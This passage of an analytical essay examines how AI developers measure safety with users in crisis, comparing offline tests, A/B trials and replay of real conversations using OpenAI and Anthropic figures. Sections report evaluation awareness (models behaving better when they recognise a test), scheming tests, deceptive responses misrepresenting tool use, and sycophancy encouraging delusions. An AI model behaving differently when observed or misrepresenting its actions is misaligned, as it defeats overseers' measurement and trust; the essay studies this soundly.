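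The size of the comparison group also affects the ethical cost. By the earlier calculation, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 5% to 1.75% takes about 480 true cases in each group. If 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, a group of 320,000 users would include about 480 such people. With one relevant response each, those left with the old model would receive 24 undesired responses instead of about 8, or 16 more. With ten responses each, they would receive about 156 more. For comparison, delaying the update for all 1.2 million at-risk users by a week would cause about 39,000 extra undesired responses, even at one response each. (The failure rates are again invented.)

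The number 16 doesn't settle the question, because one of those responses might go to someone in severe crisis. Judging by that number, though, a short trial may do much less harm than a long delay. The developer could reduce the risk by excluding minors, keeping crisis banners and human alerts in both groups, and stopping as soon as one model was clearly worse. A staggered release of a week or two is easier to defend than holding back a group indefinitely, particularly if the company would have released the update gradually anyway for technical reasons.

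Replay avoids the dilemma, because the old model can respond to past conversations without anyone receiving its replies. But it can't show what a person would have written next, or whether they would have sought help.

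## Why do tests and traffic give different answers?

A test and a sample of real traffic can give different figures for the effect of safety tuning, even when nothing else has changed. OpenAI's offline tests concentrate on especially difficult cases, so an update that helps those cases more than common ones will look better in the tests than in traffic.

### The mix of conversations

A failure rate is an average over types of conversation. To calculate it, we multiply each type's share of the conversations by the failure rate on that type, then add up the results:

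failure rate = Σ (share of type) × (failure rate on type)

A model can fail at the same rate on each type of conversation in a test and in traffic, but its overall failure rate will still differ if the mix of types differs. Suppose users state their distress explicitly in 95% of at-risk conversations, and the other 5% are hard cases, such as those with only indirect signs of danger.

| Type | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Failures per 10,000 conversations |
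|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 95% | 2% → 1% | 190 → 95 |
| Hard | 5% | 60% → 10% | 300 → 50 |
| All | 100% | 4.9% → 1.45% | 490 → 145 |

On a benchmark made up entirely of hard cases, the failure rate would fall from 60% to 10%, a reduction of 83%. Failures in traffic would fall from 490 to 145, a reduction of 70%. Both figures are correct. If the update did nothing for explicit cases, traffic would still have 190 failures on those cases and its total reduction would be only 51%, while the benchmark result would still be 83%.

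The reduction in traffic is an average of the reductions for each type of case, weighted by each type's share of the old failures. Hard cases are 5% of the conversations here but 61% of the old failures, so they strongly affect the average. Case mix alone could explain OpenAI's October figures for psychosis and mania (an 89% reduction in the test and 65% in traffic) if 73% of the old failures in traffic came from cases like those in the test and the rest did not improve.

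The traffic figure counts every failure equally. If a failure in a hard case did ten times as much harm as one in an explicit case, the update in the table would reduce total harm by 81%, which is close to the benchmark's figure. A developer who cares most about the worst outcomes has reason to look at the benchmark even though it does not resemble traffic.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports three measurements of the same change of model. For the estimate on representative traffic, OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last response in past conversations. The table shows the failure rates on self-harm.

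| Conversations | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult fixed conversations | 4.7% | 1.3% | 72% |
| Adversarial simulated users | 4.5% | 2.3% | 49% |
| Representative traffic | 0.0036% | 0.0027% | 25% |

The rates in the last row are tiny because they cover all conversations, including harmless ones. But the harmless conversations can't explain why the relative reduction is smaller. If the model never fails in them, they lower both rates by the same proportion, which leaves the relative reduction unchanged unless the grader wrongly flags some of them as failures.

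A difference in the mix of at-risk conversations could explain it, but so could chance. In a sample of 300,000 responses, the rates in the last row would mean about 11 and 8 failures. OpenAI did not publish a margin of error for these estimates. The pattern also varied by category: emotional reliance failures fell by 68% with simulated users and 41% in representative traffic, while mental health failures fell by 40% with simulated users and 50% in representative traffic.

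### Tests built from past failures

OpenAI chose the conversations in its Production Benchmarks partly because earlier models had handled them badly. Selecting cases this way can make a model appear to improve even if it has not changed.

Suppose a developer runs a model once on 1,000 conversations. The model has a 10% chance of failing in each of 500 easier ones and a 50% chance in each of 500 harder ones, so it fails in about 50 of the easier ones and 250 of the harder ones. The developer keeps those 300 as a test. If the developer runs the same model on them again, it will fail in only about 5 of the 50 and 125 of the 250, so the failure rate drops from 100% to about 43%. It drops because many of the original failures were partly due to chance.

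A new model exactly as good as the old one would also fail in 43% of the 300 conversations. Comparing this with the original 100% would show a 57% reduction even though the new model was no better. The developer must therefore run the old model again on the same conversations. OpenAI did this in October 2025 for its new tests on mental health and emotional reliance, so this kind of luck doesn't explain the improvement on those tests.

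Running the old model again does not remove all the bias, because the test still consists mostly of the kinds of conversation in which the old model fails most often. A new model might have the opposite weaknesses, failing in 10% of the conversations that were harder for the old model and 50% of those that were easier. Both models fail in 30% of the original 1,000 conversations. On the 300 selected conversations, however, the old model fails in 130 and the new one in 50. The developer would measure a 62% reduction in failures even though the new model is no better overall.

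To check for this, the developer could build a second test from the new model's failures and run both models on it. In this example, the second test would reverse the result, with the new model failing 43% of cases and the old one 17%. A random sample of conversations would show no difference between them. OpenAI has not published a test built from the October model's failures, but it measured a 65 to 80% reduction in failures in real traffic. The October gains are therefore unlikely to have come only from how it chose the test cases.

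### Other reasons for a gap

A test that lacks some types of conversation will usually overstate the improvement, since developers tend to work on the problems they measure. HealthBench has only three conversations about psychosis among its 5,000. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* also compared HealthBench's overall scores with its mental health scores, using a sample of 500 conversations. The mental health scores ranged from 3.4 percentage points below the overall score to 4.7 points above it, depending on the deployment.

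Models can also fail in ways that nobody has thought to test. Williams and colleagues describe how GPT-5.1 began to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, a fault that OpenAI was not tracking at the time. To find types of failure that a test misses, a developer can read a random sample of real conversations and count how many don't fit any of the test's categories.

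Training and grading with the same taxonomy, as discussed earlier, is likely to exaggerate the improvement in both tests and traffic. The exaggeration may be larger in a test whose conversations fit the taxonomy's categories neatly, since real conversations often don't. It will be larger still if the model has trained on similar conversations. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, discloses that its tests for one security problem used some of the training data and that its cybersecurity tests did not overlap with the training data. OpenAI doesn't say whether its mental health tests overlap with the training data. Clinicians who have never seen the taxonomy could check for exaggeration by comparing responses from the old and new models without knowing which is which.

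A test becomes saturated when models score so close to 100% that it can no longer distinguish them, and it then understates any further improvement. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said that its older standard safety test no longer gave "a useful signal of incremental changes". The newer tests may be becoming saturated too. GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant both scored 100% on simulated conversations about mental health in May 2026, while the older GPT-5.1 Instant scored 82%. The test can still identify a weak model, but it can't show whether GPT-5.3 was better than GPT-5.2. A developer can add harder cases, but the selection problem returns if those are cases that the latest model failed.

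Users may also write differently after an update, which affects traffic but not a fixed test. In the earlier example of explicit and hard cases, traffic showed a 70% reduction. If the new model draws out more indirect disclosures and the share of hard cases rises from 5% to 10%, the measured reduction will be 61%. If people with hard cases leave and the share falls to 2%, it will be 76%, even though the model is the same in all three situations. A developer can check for this effect by sorting the conversations from both periods into types and calculating both failure rates with each type's share from before the update.

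Failure rates in traffic vary even without a new model. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of failure in ChatGPT and found that the typical rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may have caused some of this variation. A developer who compares one week before an update with one week after could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the training.

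### Can reweighting fix the test?

If the gap comes only from the mix of conversations, a developer can correct for it by weighting the test's failure rate on each kind of case by that kind's share of traffic. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of the explicit and hard cases described above. Its overall failure rate falls from 31% to 5.5%, a reduction of 82%. In traffic, 95% of the cases are explicit and 5% are hard. With those weights, the failure rate falls from 4.9% to 1.45%, the same 70% reduction that the developer would measure in traffic.

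Reweighting test results to match traffic works only if the conversation types are specific enough. In OpenAI's three automated tests from October 2025, which covered psychosis and mania, self-harm, and emotional reliance, the average failure rate fell by 86%. Weighting the tests by each category's share of ChatGPT messages changes this reduction only to 82%, which is still larger than any OpenAI reported for traffic. The reweighting corrects the mix of topics, but the test conversations within each topic are still unusually difficult. A useful correction would require data on how common each level of difficulty is in traffic.

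Reweighting can't correct for types of conversation that are missing from the test, because the test provides no failure rate to weight. Suppose that 92% of at-risk conversations are explicit, 5% are hard cases of the kind in the test, and 3% are in coded language, which the test does not include. The model fails in 70% of the coded conversations both before and after the update. The true failure rate falls from 6.94% to 3.52%, a reduction of 49%, but the reweighted test shows a reduction of 71%.

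If the developer has no information about the coded conversations, the model's failure rate on them could be anywhere from 0% to 100% in each period. The overall reduction could then be anywhere from 9% to 82%, which makes the estimate almost useless even though coded conversations are only 3% of the total.

Developers can often do better by starting with real conversations and sampling more of the hard ones. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach, called stratified sampling, for rare failures. A random sample of 1,000 at-risk conversations would contain about 50 hard cases, which would give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the old model's 60% failure rate. Sampling 500 explicit and 500 hard cases instead would reduce the margin to about 4 points. The developer would then reweight the two groups by their true shares. However, someone first has to sort the traffic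 into types, and a detector that misses coded language would leave it out of this sample too.

### OpenAI's scores after October 2025

OpenAI has continued to publish test scores with each new model. ChatGPT's two main lines of models are Instant, which replies quickly, and Thinking, which reasons at length before replying. The October update was to the Instant line.

OpenAI kept using the tests it introduced with that update until December. On mental health, the failure rate rose from 5.6% for the October model to 11.7% for GPT-5.1 Instant in November, then fell to 0.5% for GPT-5.2 Instant. On emotional reliance, the rates for the same three models were 1.4%, 5.5% and 6.2%. The last rate is more than four times the October model's, though still much lower than the August model's. In the December card, OpenAI wrote that the new models had especially improved on its self-harm, mental health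 and emotional reliance tests. That was true of GPT-5.2 Thinking in all three categories, but not of GPT-5.2 Instant on emotional reliance.

In March 2026, OpenAI switched its mental health and emotional reliance tests to adversarial simulated users and added a simulated test for self-harm. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the saturation of older tests as one reason. The next table shows the share of responses that broke OpenAI's policies in these simulations. The Thinking figures come from the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, and the Instant figures come from the GPT-5.5 Instant card, published in May.

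| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 24.7% | 14.3% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 2.5% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 18.2% | 2.4% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.0% | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.1% | 3.7% | 8.7% |

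The large improvement came with GPT-5.2. Since then, mental health scores have barely moved, while self-harm scores have worsened in both lines. GPT-5.5 Thinking failed on self-harm nearly three times as often as GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI does not explain why in its card.

As with the August and October models, later models' scores changed from card to card, so it is important to compare models within one card. GPT-5.1 Instant's failure rate on fixed conversations about self-harm was 7.5% in December, 12.6% in March and 16.4% in May. OpenAI says that it uses the latest version of each older model and that scores "may vary slightly", but this rate more than doubled. Comparing GPT-5.1 Instant's December rate with GPT-5.5 Instant's May rate of 12.2% would suggest that failures rose by 63%, but within the May card, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate was 26% lower than GPT-5.1 Instant's.

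OpenAI doesn't publish the number of conversations in each category, but its May results imply that the extremism category had at most 88, assuming one response per conversation. GPT-5.3 Instant passed all of them and GPT-5.5 Instant failed 5.7%, yet the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which counts only the conversations where one model passes and the other fails. When all of those favor the same model, six are enough for significance at the usual 5% level, so GPT-5.5 Instant can have failed no more than five. If the self-harm category is that small, a change of two or three percentage points is only two or three conversations.

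### When tests and traffic moved in opposite directions

OpenAI's system cards contain several cases where a new model did worse in the tests but no worse with real users. The most detailed comparison is from November 2025, when OpenAI published results from A/B tests of GPT-5.1 alongside the offline test results.

| GPT-5.1 compared with its predecessor | Failure rate in offline tests | Real users |
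|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | 5.6% → 11.7% | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Instant, emotional reliance | 1.4% → 5.5% | Worse, low confidence |
| Instant, self-harm | Intent: 10.7% → 9.1%; instructions: 5.7% → 5.0% | No change, low confidence |
| Thinking, mental health | 53.4% → 31.6% | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | 18.8% → 21.5% | Better, high confidence |
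| Thinking, self-harm | Intent: 4.1% → 4.2%; instructions: 2.1% → 5.0% | Better, low confidence |

For GPT-5.1 Instant, failures on mental health doubled in the offline test, while results in real traffic seemed to improve slightly. OpenAI said this was because the two methods measure different things. The offline conversations are close to a "worst case", while A/B tests can also capture changes in how users behave.

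That explanation is plausible, and the case-mix formula shows how it could work. Suppose the failure rate falls from 2% to 1% in explicit cases but rises from 60% to 66% in hard ones. A benchmark with only hard cases would show 10% more failures, while traffic would show 13% fewer.

But OpenAI's results don't establish that this happened, because in both cases at least one of the two measurements is too uncertain to show that they conflict. OpenAI had low statistical confidence in Instant's improvement on mental health, so the model's behavior in traffic might have stayed the same or become worse. For Thinking on emotional reliance, OpenAI was confident about the improvement in traffic, but the offline rise from 18.8% to 21.5% could easily be chance in a test of 300 conversations.

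Tests and traffic gave different results again for GPT-5.3 Instant, in March 2026. Its failure rate on self-harm was 10.5% in fixed conversations, up from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 Instant, and 8.9% with simulated users, up from 8.0%. But OpenAI reported that it "did not observe an increase" in undesired responses on self-harm during online tests, and promised to investigate the disparities.

Failing to observe an increase is weak evidence unless the online test was large. The rise in fixed conversations was 36%. If the failure rate in real at-risk conversations was 1%, detecting a rise that large would take about 14,000 true cases per model, by the earlier sample-size formula. With true cases at 0.05% of messages, OpenAI would have to sample about 28 million messages per model. It did not disclose how many it sampled.

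Other offline results were concerning. On HealthBench, GPT-5.3 Instant was worse than its predecessor at handling emergencies, particularly at judging when to ask for more context before referring someone to care. When OpenAI published new scores for both models in May, the gap on self-harm with simulated users had widened. The failure rate was 2.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant and 7.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant.

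The May card, for GPT-5.5 Instant, reported another disagreement between tests and traffic. With simulated users, failures on emotional reliance rose from 0.5% to 3.7%, which OpenAI said was not statistically significant, and failures on self-harm rose from 7.6% to 8.7%. OpenAI again observed no increase online, this time in any of the three categories, and again promised to investigate the differences. It did not report the findings of the investigation it promised in March.

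OpenAI has a more specific explanation for a similar gap between tests and traffic in deception, meaning responses that misrepresent what the model did or how it reasoned. In OpenAI's December card, the rate of deception in real traffic fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.6% with GPT-5.2 Thinking. But when testers removed an image, asked about it anyway and required a strict answer format, GPT-5.2 Thinking invented an answer 89% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI examined the failures and found that the strict format partly caused them. A model told to output only a whole number cannot say that the image is missing. Few users make such a request without an image, so these failures have little effect on the rate in traffic.

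Reading the failed responses can also show that the grader was wrong. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking had become worse at responding to self-harm prompts with images. A month later, it examined GPT-5.2's failures on the same kind of test and found that the grader had marked some acceptable responses as unsafe. Grading errors may also explain some of the decline reported in November. OpenAI has not published a similar explanation for the disagreements on self-harm in March and May.

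Williams and colleagues checked more systematically whether OpenAI's difficult tests predict what happens in traffic. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of disallowed content in traffic rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between Thinking models. The tests predicted the right direction in 7 of the 13, about what chance would give. With so few cases, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 25% to 81%, and the paper does not report results for conversations about distress separately.

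The paper still recommends difficult tests for finding rare, severe failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. A tester can instead write a conversation that might cause the failure and run it as many times as needed.

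## Can replaying real conversations close the gap?

Replay gives a new model the opening of a real past conversation and grades how it continues. The openings keep the language of real users, and a random sample of them also keeps the natural mix of topics, which difficult tests deliberately distort. Williams and colleagues describe how OpenAI does it:

1. Staff take a random sample of recent conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, after software has removed identifying details.
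2. They cut each conversation at one of the user's messages and delete everything after it.
3. The new model writes the next response.
4. An LLM judge with fixed instructions grades the responses, which gives a forecast of the failure rate.
5. After the release, the same judge grades the new model's responses to real users, and OpenAI compares the result with the forecast.

Most offline tests have nothing like the fifth step, because their scores don't correspond to any rate in traffic.

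Replay also lets a developer compare two models on identical inputs, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old model fails on 50 of 500 at-risk openings and the new one fails on 20, including 15 that the old model also failed. The failure rate has fallen by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. To get the same margin from separate samples of traffic before and after an update, the developer would need about 840 conversations from each period.

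### Anthropic's three tests

In December 2025, Anthropic published results for several Claude models on three tests about suicide and self-harm. The first used single messages written for the test, and the second used conversations of several turns. The third replayed real conversations in which users had described struggles with their mental health, suicide or self-harm. Older Claude models had written the earlier responses, some of them poor, and the newer models continued from the middle. Anthropic calls this technique prefilling. Changing direction partway through a conversation is difficult, as it is in OpenAI's seeded tests.

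The table shows how often each model responded appropriately. The single-message row covers only messages with a clear risk.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Relative reduction in failures, Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 50% |
| Several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% | 68% |
| Replay | 36% | 73% | 91% | 86% |

The same change of model therefore looks like a gain of 1.4, 30 or 55 percentage points, depending on the test. Opus 4.1 had little room to improve on single messages and the most on the replay, which began from conversations that had often already gone wrong.

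The relative reductions are uncertain. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives Opus 4.5 a margin of error of plus or minus 10 points on the multi-turn test, which implies that the test used only about 50 conversations. If Opus 4.1 was tested on the same number, the 68% reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 85%, so the replay may not have shown a larger proportional improvement than the multi-turn test did.

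The February card also corrects a replay score. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 70% of the time, but that score came from an earlier version of the model. At 70%, the reduction from Opus 4.1 would have been 53%, and Opus 4.5 would have ranked below Sonnet 4.5. Two versions of a model with the same name differed by 21 points, so there is reason to check that a company tested the version it released.

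Opus 4.6 had the best replay score, though its lead over Opus 4.5 was within the margin of error. In July 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gave single-message and multi-turn scores for suicide and self-harm but no replay score. Opus 5 responded appropriately in 69% of multi-turn conversations, compared with 86% for Opus 4.5 in December. Anthropic updates its tests, which changes older models' scores, so the lower score doesn't show that Claude got worse.

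The July card shows how much a replay might miss if it leaves out the rest of the product. The 69% score came from API tests without a system prompt. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, the score was 90%. The failure rate fell from 31% to 10%. This 68% reduction is as large as the multi-turn improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, and it required no further training. Some of the API tests also ran with the model's extended reasoning switched off, which may explain part of the difference. Anthropic ran its December tests, including the replay, without a system prompt.

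Anthropic also used replay to test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which is dangerous when someone is losing touch with reality. In simulated conversations, the three newer models scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. But in the replay, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%.

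Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasized pushback, sometimes more than users would want, and says it reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. The scores may also be low because Anthropic did not select these conversations for bad responses. Some may have contained nothing to correct, so a model could carry on as before without doing anything wrong.

### Did replay predict what happened after release?

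Williams and colleagues replayed conversations to forecast 20 kinds of failure in OpenAI's Thinking models. The dishonest and evasive behaviours on their list, such as lying about using a tool, came from work OpenAI researchers published in December 2025. Three of the 20 concern distress: unsafe help with self-harm, reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs ("mental health"), and encouraging harmful dependence ("emotional reliance").

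The forecasts were fairly good. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses would be about 7 or 15. Replay predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases of large change, while OpenAI's difficult tests did about as well as chance on the same cases.

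None of those 13 cases involved distress. GPT-5.4 Thinking was the only model for which the researchers made predictions without seeing the outcome, and their distress forecasts for it were much less impressive.

| Failures per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in real traffic | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
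| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

In all three categories, assuming no change would have been more accurate than OpenAI's estimate. The differences for self-harm and mental health are small enough to be chance, but the rise in emotional reliance failures is not. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI used replay to estimate that these failures would fall by 41%, but they became two and a half times as common in real traffic.

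It isn't clear why. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. If the forecast is still wrong, the replay environment is causing the error, for example because its software doesn't work quite as it does in ChatGPT. If the forecast is right for GPT-5.4's own conversations but wrong for those from GPT-5.2, the conversations have changed. Such changes put the forecast off by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any of the 20 categories. The forecast for emotional reliance was off by a factor of three, so at least part of that error came from the environment. The researchers say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause, a difference between the systems that generated the replayed and the real responses.

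Self-harm is the one distress category for which the paper has difficult tests, replay forecasts and real traffic for three successive releases.

| Change of Thinking model | Failure rate in difficult tests | Replay, per 100,000 responses | Real traffic, per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 5.1% → 7.2% | 5.8 → 6.2 | 5.6 → 5.5 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 7.2% → 4.7% | 7.3 → 1.3 | 5.5 → 5.0 |
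| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 4.7% → 1.3% | 6.2 → 5.5 | 5.0 → 3.7 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, failures fell by 75% in the difficult tests and by 34% in real traffic. With about 200,000 conversations, a rate of 5 in 100,000 means only 10 failures, so the 34% fall could be due to chance. Rare failures are no easier to count in a random sample of replayed conversations, which may explain why the worst forecast in the table predicted an 82% fall for GPT-5.2 when the actual fall was 9%.

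These figures are not enough to determine what the October 2025 update did, because OpenAI applied it to the Instant line. OpenAI could find out by having the August and October versions of the Instant model respond to the same past conversations.

### Can models tell that it's a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its score will overstate how well it treats real users.

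An update can even produce an improvement that exists only in tests. Suppose a model fails in 2% of at-risk conversations when it recognizes a test and 10% when it doesn't. The old version recognizes 30% of a benchmark's conversations as tests and the new version recognizes 90%. The failure rate on the benchmark falls from 7.6% to 2.8%, a 63% reduction, even though nothing has changed for real users, whose conversations neither version mistakes for a test. (All these rates are invented.)

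Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by giving a separate copy of the model complete transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests. The format usually revealed that a transcript was a test, for example when a question looked like an exam. Some of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people who were trying out the chatbot or doing schoolwork.

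A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested otherwise. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for good behaviour. They found such statements in 0.007% of replayed conversations and 0.018% of real ones, compared with 27% of tests designed to tempt the model into scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims. They found none in tests of maths and coding ability, although the separate copy had recognized nearly all of those as tests.

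There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that this awareness had already influenced the results of tests for misaligned behaviour. But the traditional tests that Williams and colleagues examined covered scheming, cheating, coding, maths and answering questions, and none was about distress. Their work doesn't show how often models recognize a simulated suicidal user as a test, or whether they respond differently when they do.

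It seems plausible that a model would recognize a test, particularly when the simulated users are as unconvincing as VERA-MH's early ones. The effect on its responses is harder to guess. It might be more careful, or it might treat the danger as less urgent because it thinks the person is imaginary. A researcher could measure the effect by adding obvious signs of a test to a random half of a set of at-risk conversations and comparing the failure rates of the two halves.

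The reassuring result for replay also may not apply when a new model continues another model's conversation. To measure awareness, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue replayed conversations that it had written itself. A new model might detect the change of style, especially if it would never have given the earlier responses.

### What replay can't reproduce

The table lists the main reasons why a test and real traffic might disagree.

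| Reason for the gap | Does replay remove it? |
|---|---|
| The test has a different mix of cases | Yes, if the sample is random |
| The test's language is artificial | Yes |
| The model recognizes the test | Mostly, on the evidence so far |
| Different people use the old and new models | Yes, when comparing two models on the same conversations |
| The grader makes mistakes or uses a poor standard | No |
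| The product adds prompts, routing or banners | Only if the tester recreates them |
| Users react differently to the new model | No |
| There are too few failures to count | No |

Replayed conversations are as difficult to grade as any other test. Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to 99.75% of risky single messages, but Anthropic's experts noticed that it sometimes gave wrong information about whether helplines keep calls confidential. It also often sent people with eating disorders to a helpline that had been disconnected since 2023. A replay graded only for harmlessness could miss both problems.

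The earlier responses in a replayed conversation cause the same problem as in seeded tests, because the new model might never have let the conversation reach that point. Anthropic acknowledges that its replay measures how well Claude recovers, not how it would behave from the start.

Where the conversation is cut therefore matters a lot. Cutting at the first sign of distress reduces the old model's influence, but it does little to test the new model in long conversations, where safeguards tend to weaken. A developer could cut the same conversation at several points, perhaps after 5, 15 and 30 messages, and see whether the new model does worse at the later ones.

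Replay also doesn't show what the user would have written next. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. Those forecasts covered a broad range of failures, most of them unrelated to distress. A single new response shows especially little about dependence. Simulating the user's replies to continue the conversation would bring back the doubts about realism that replay was meant to avoid.

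Anthropic's sample may also be unrepresentative, because the conversations came from people who had pressed a feedback button in the app. Someone annoyed by a clumsy referral to a helpline might well press it, but someone drifting into a delusion and enjoying the chatbot's agreement has no obvious reason to. Anthropic's 91% is therefore a score on reported conversations, not an estimate of how often Claude responds well to users in distress. OpenAI's random sample is better in this respect, though it also excludes people who don't share their data.

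### Replay without private data

Outsiders rarely have private traffic to replay, but they can use the public WildChat collection. It was a better substitute than Sheahan and Carroll had reason to expect, given that its conversations were two to three years old. Williams and colleagues report that predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure in real traffic, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

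Those averages cover all kinds of failure, and WildChat is less useful for measuring failures with users in distress. If self-harm failures are as rare in WildChat as in ChatGPT, at around 4 in 100,000 responses, replaying 100,000 conversations would turn up about four. An update that halved the rate would reduce that to about two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies, using 10,000 WildChat prompts for each. That was enough to rank the models on general misbehaviour, but at the same rate it would yield less than one self-harm failure per model. They suggest that AI companies check public datasets of conversations people have agreed to share against their own private traffic. A dataset for studying distress would need thousands of conversations from at-risk people willing to let strangers read them.
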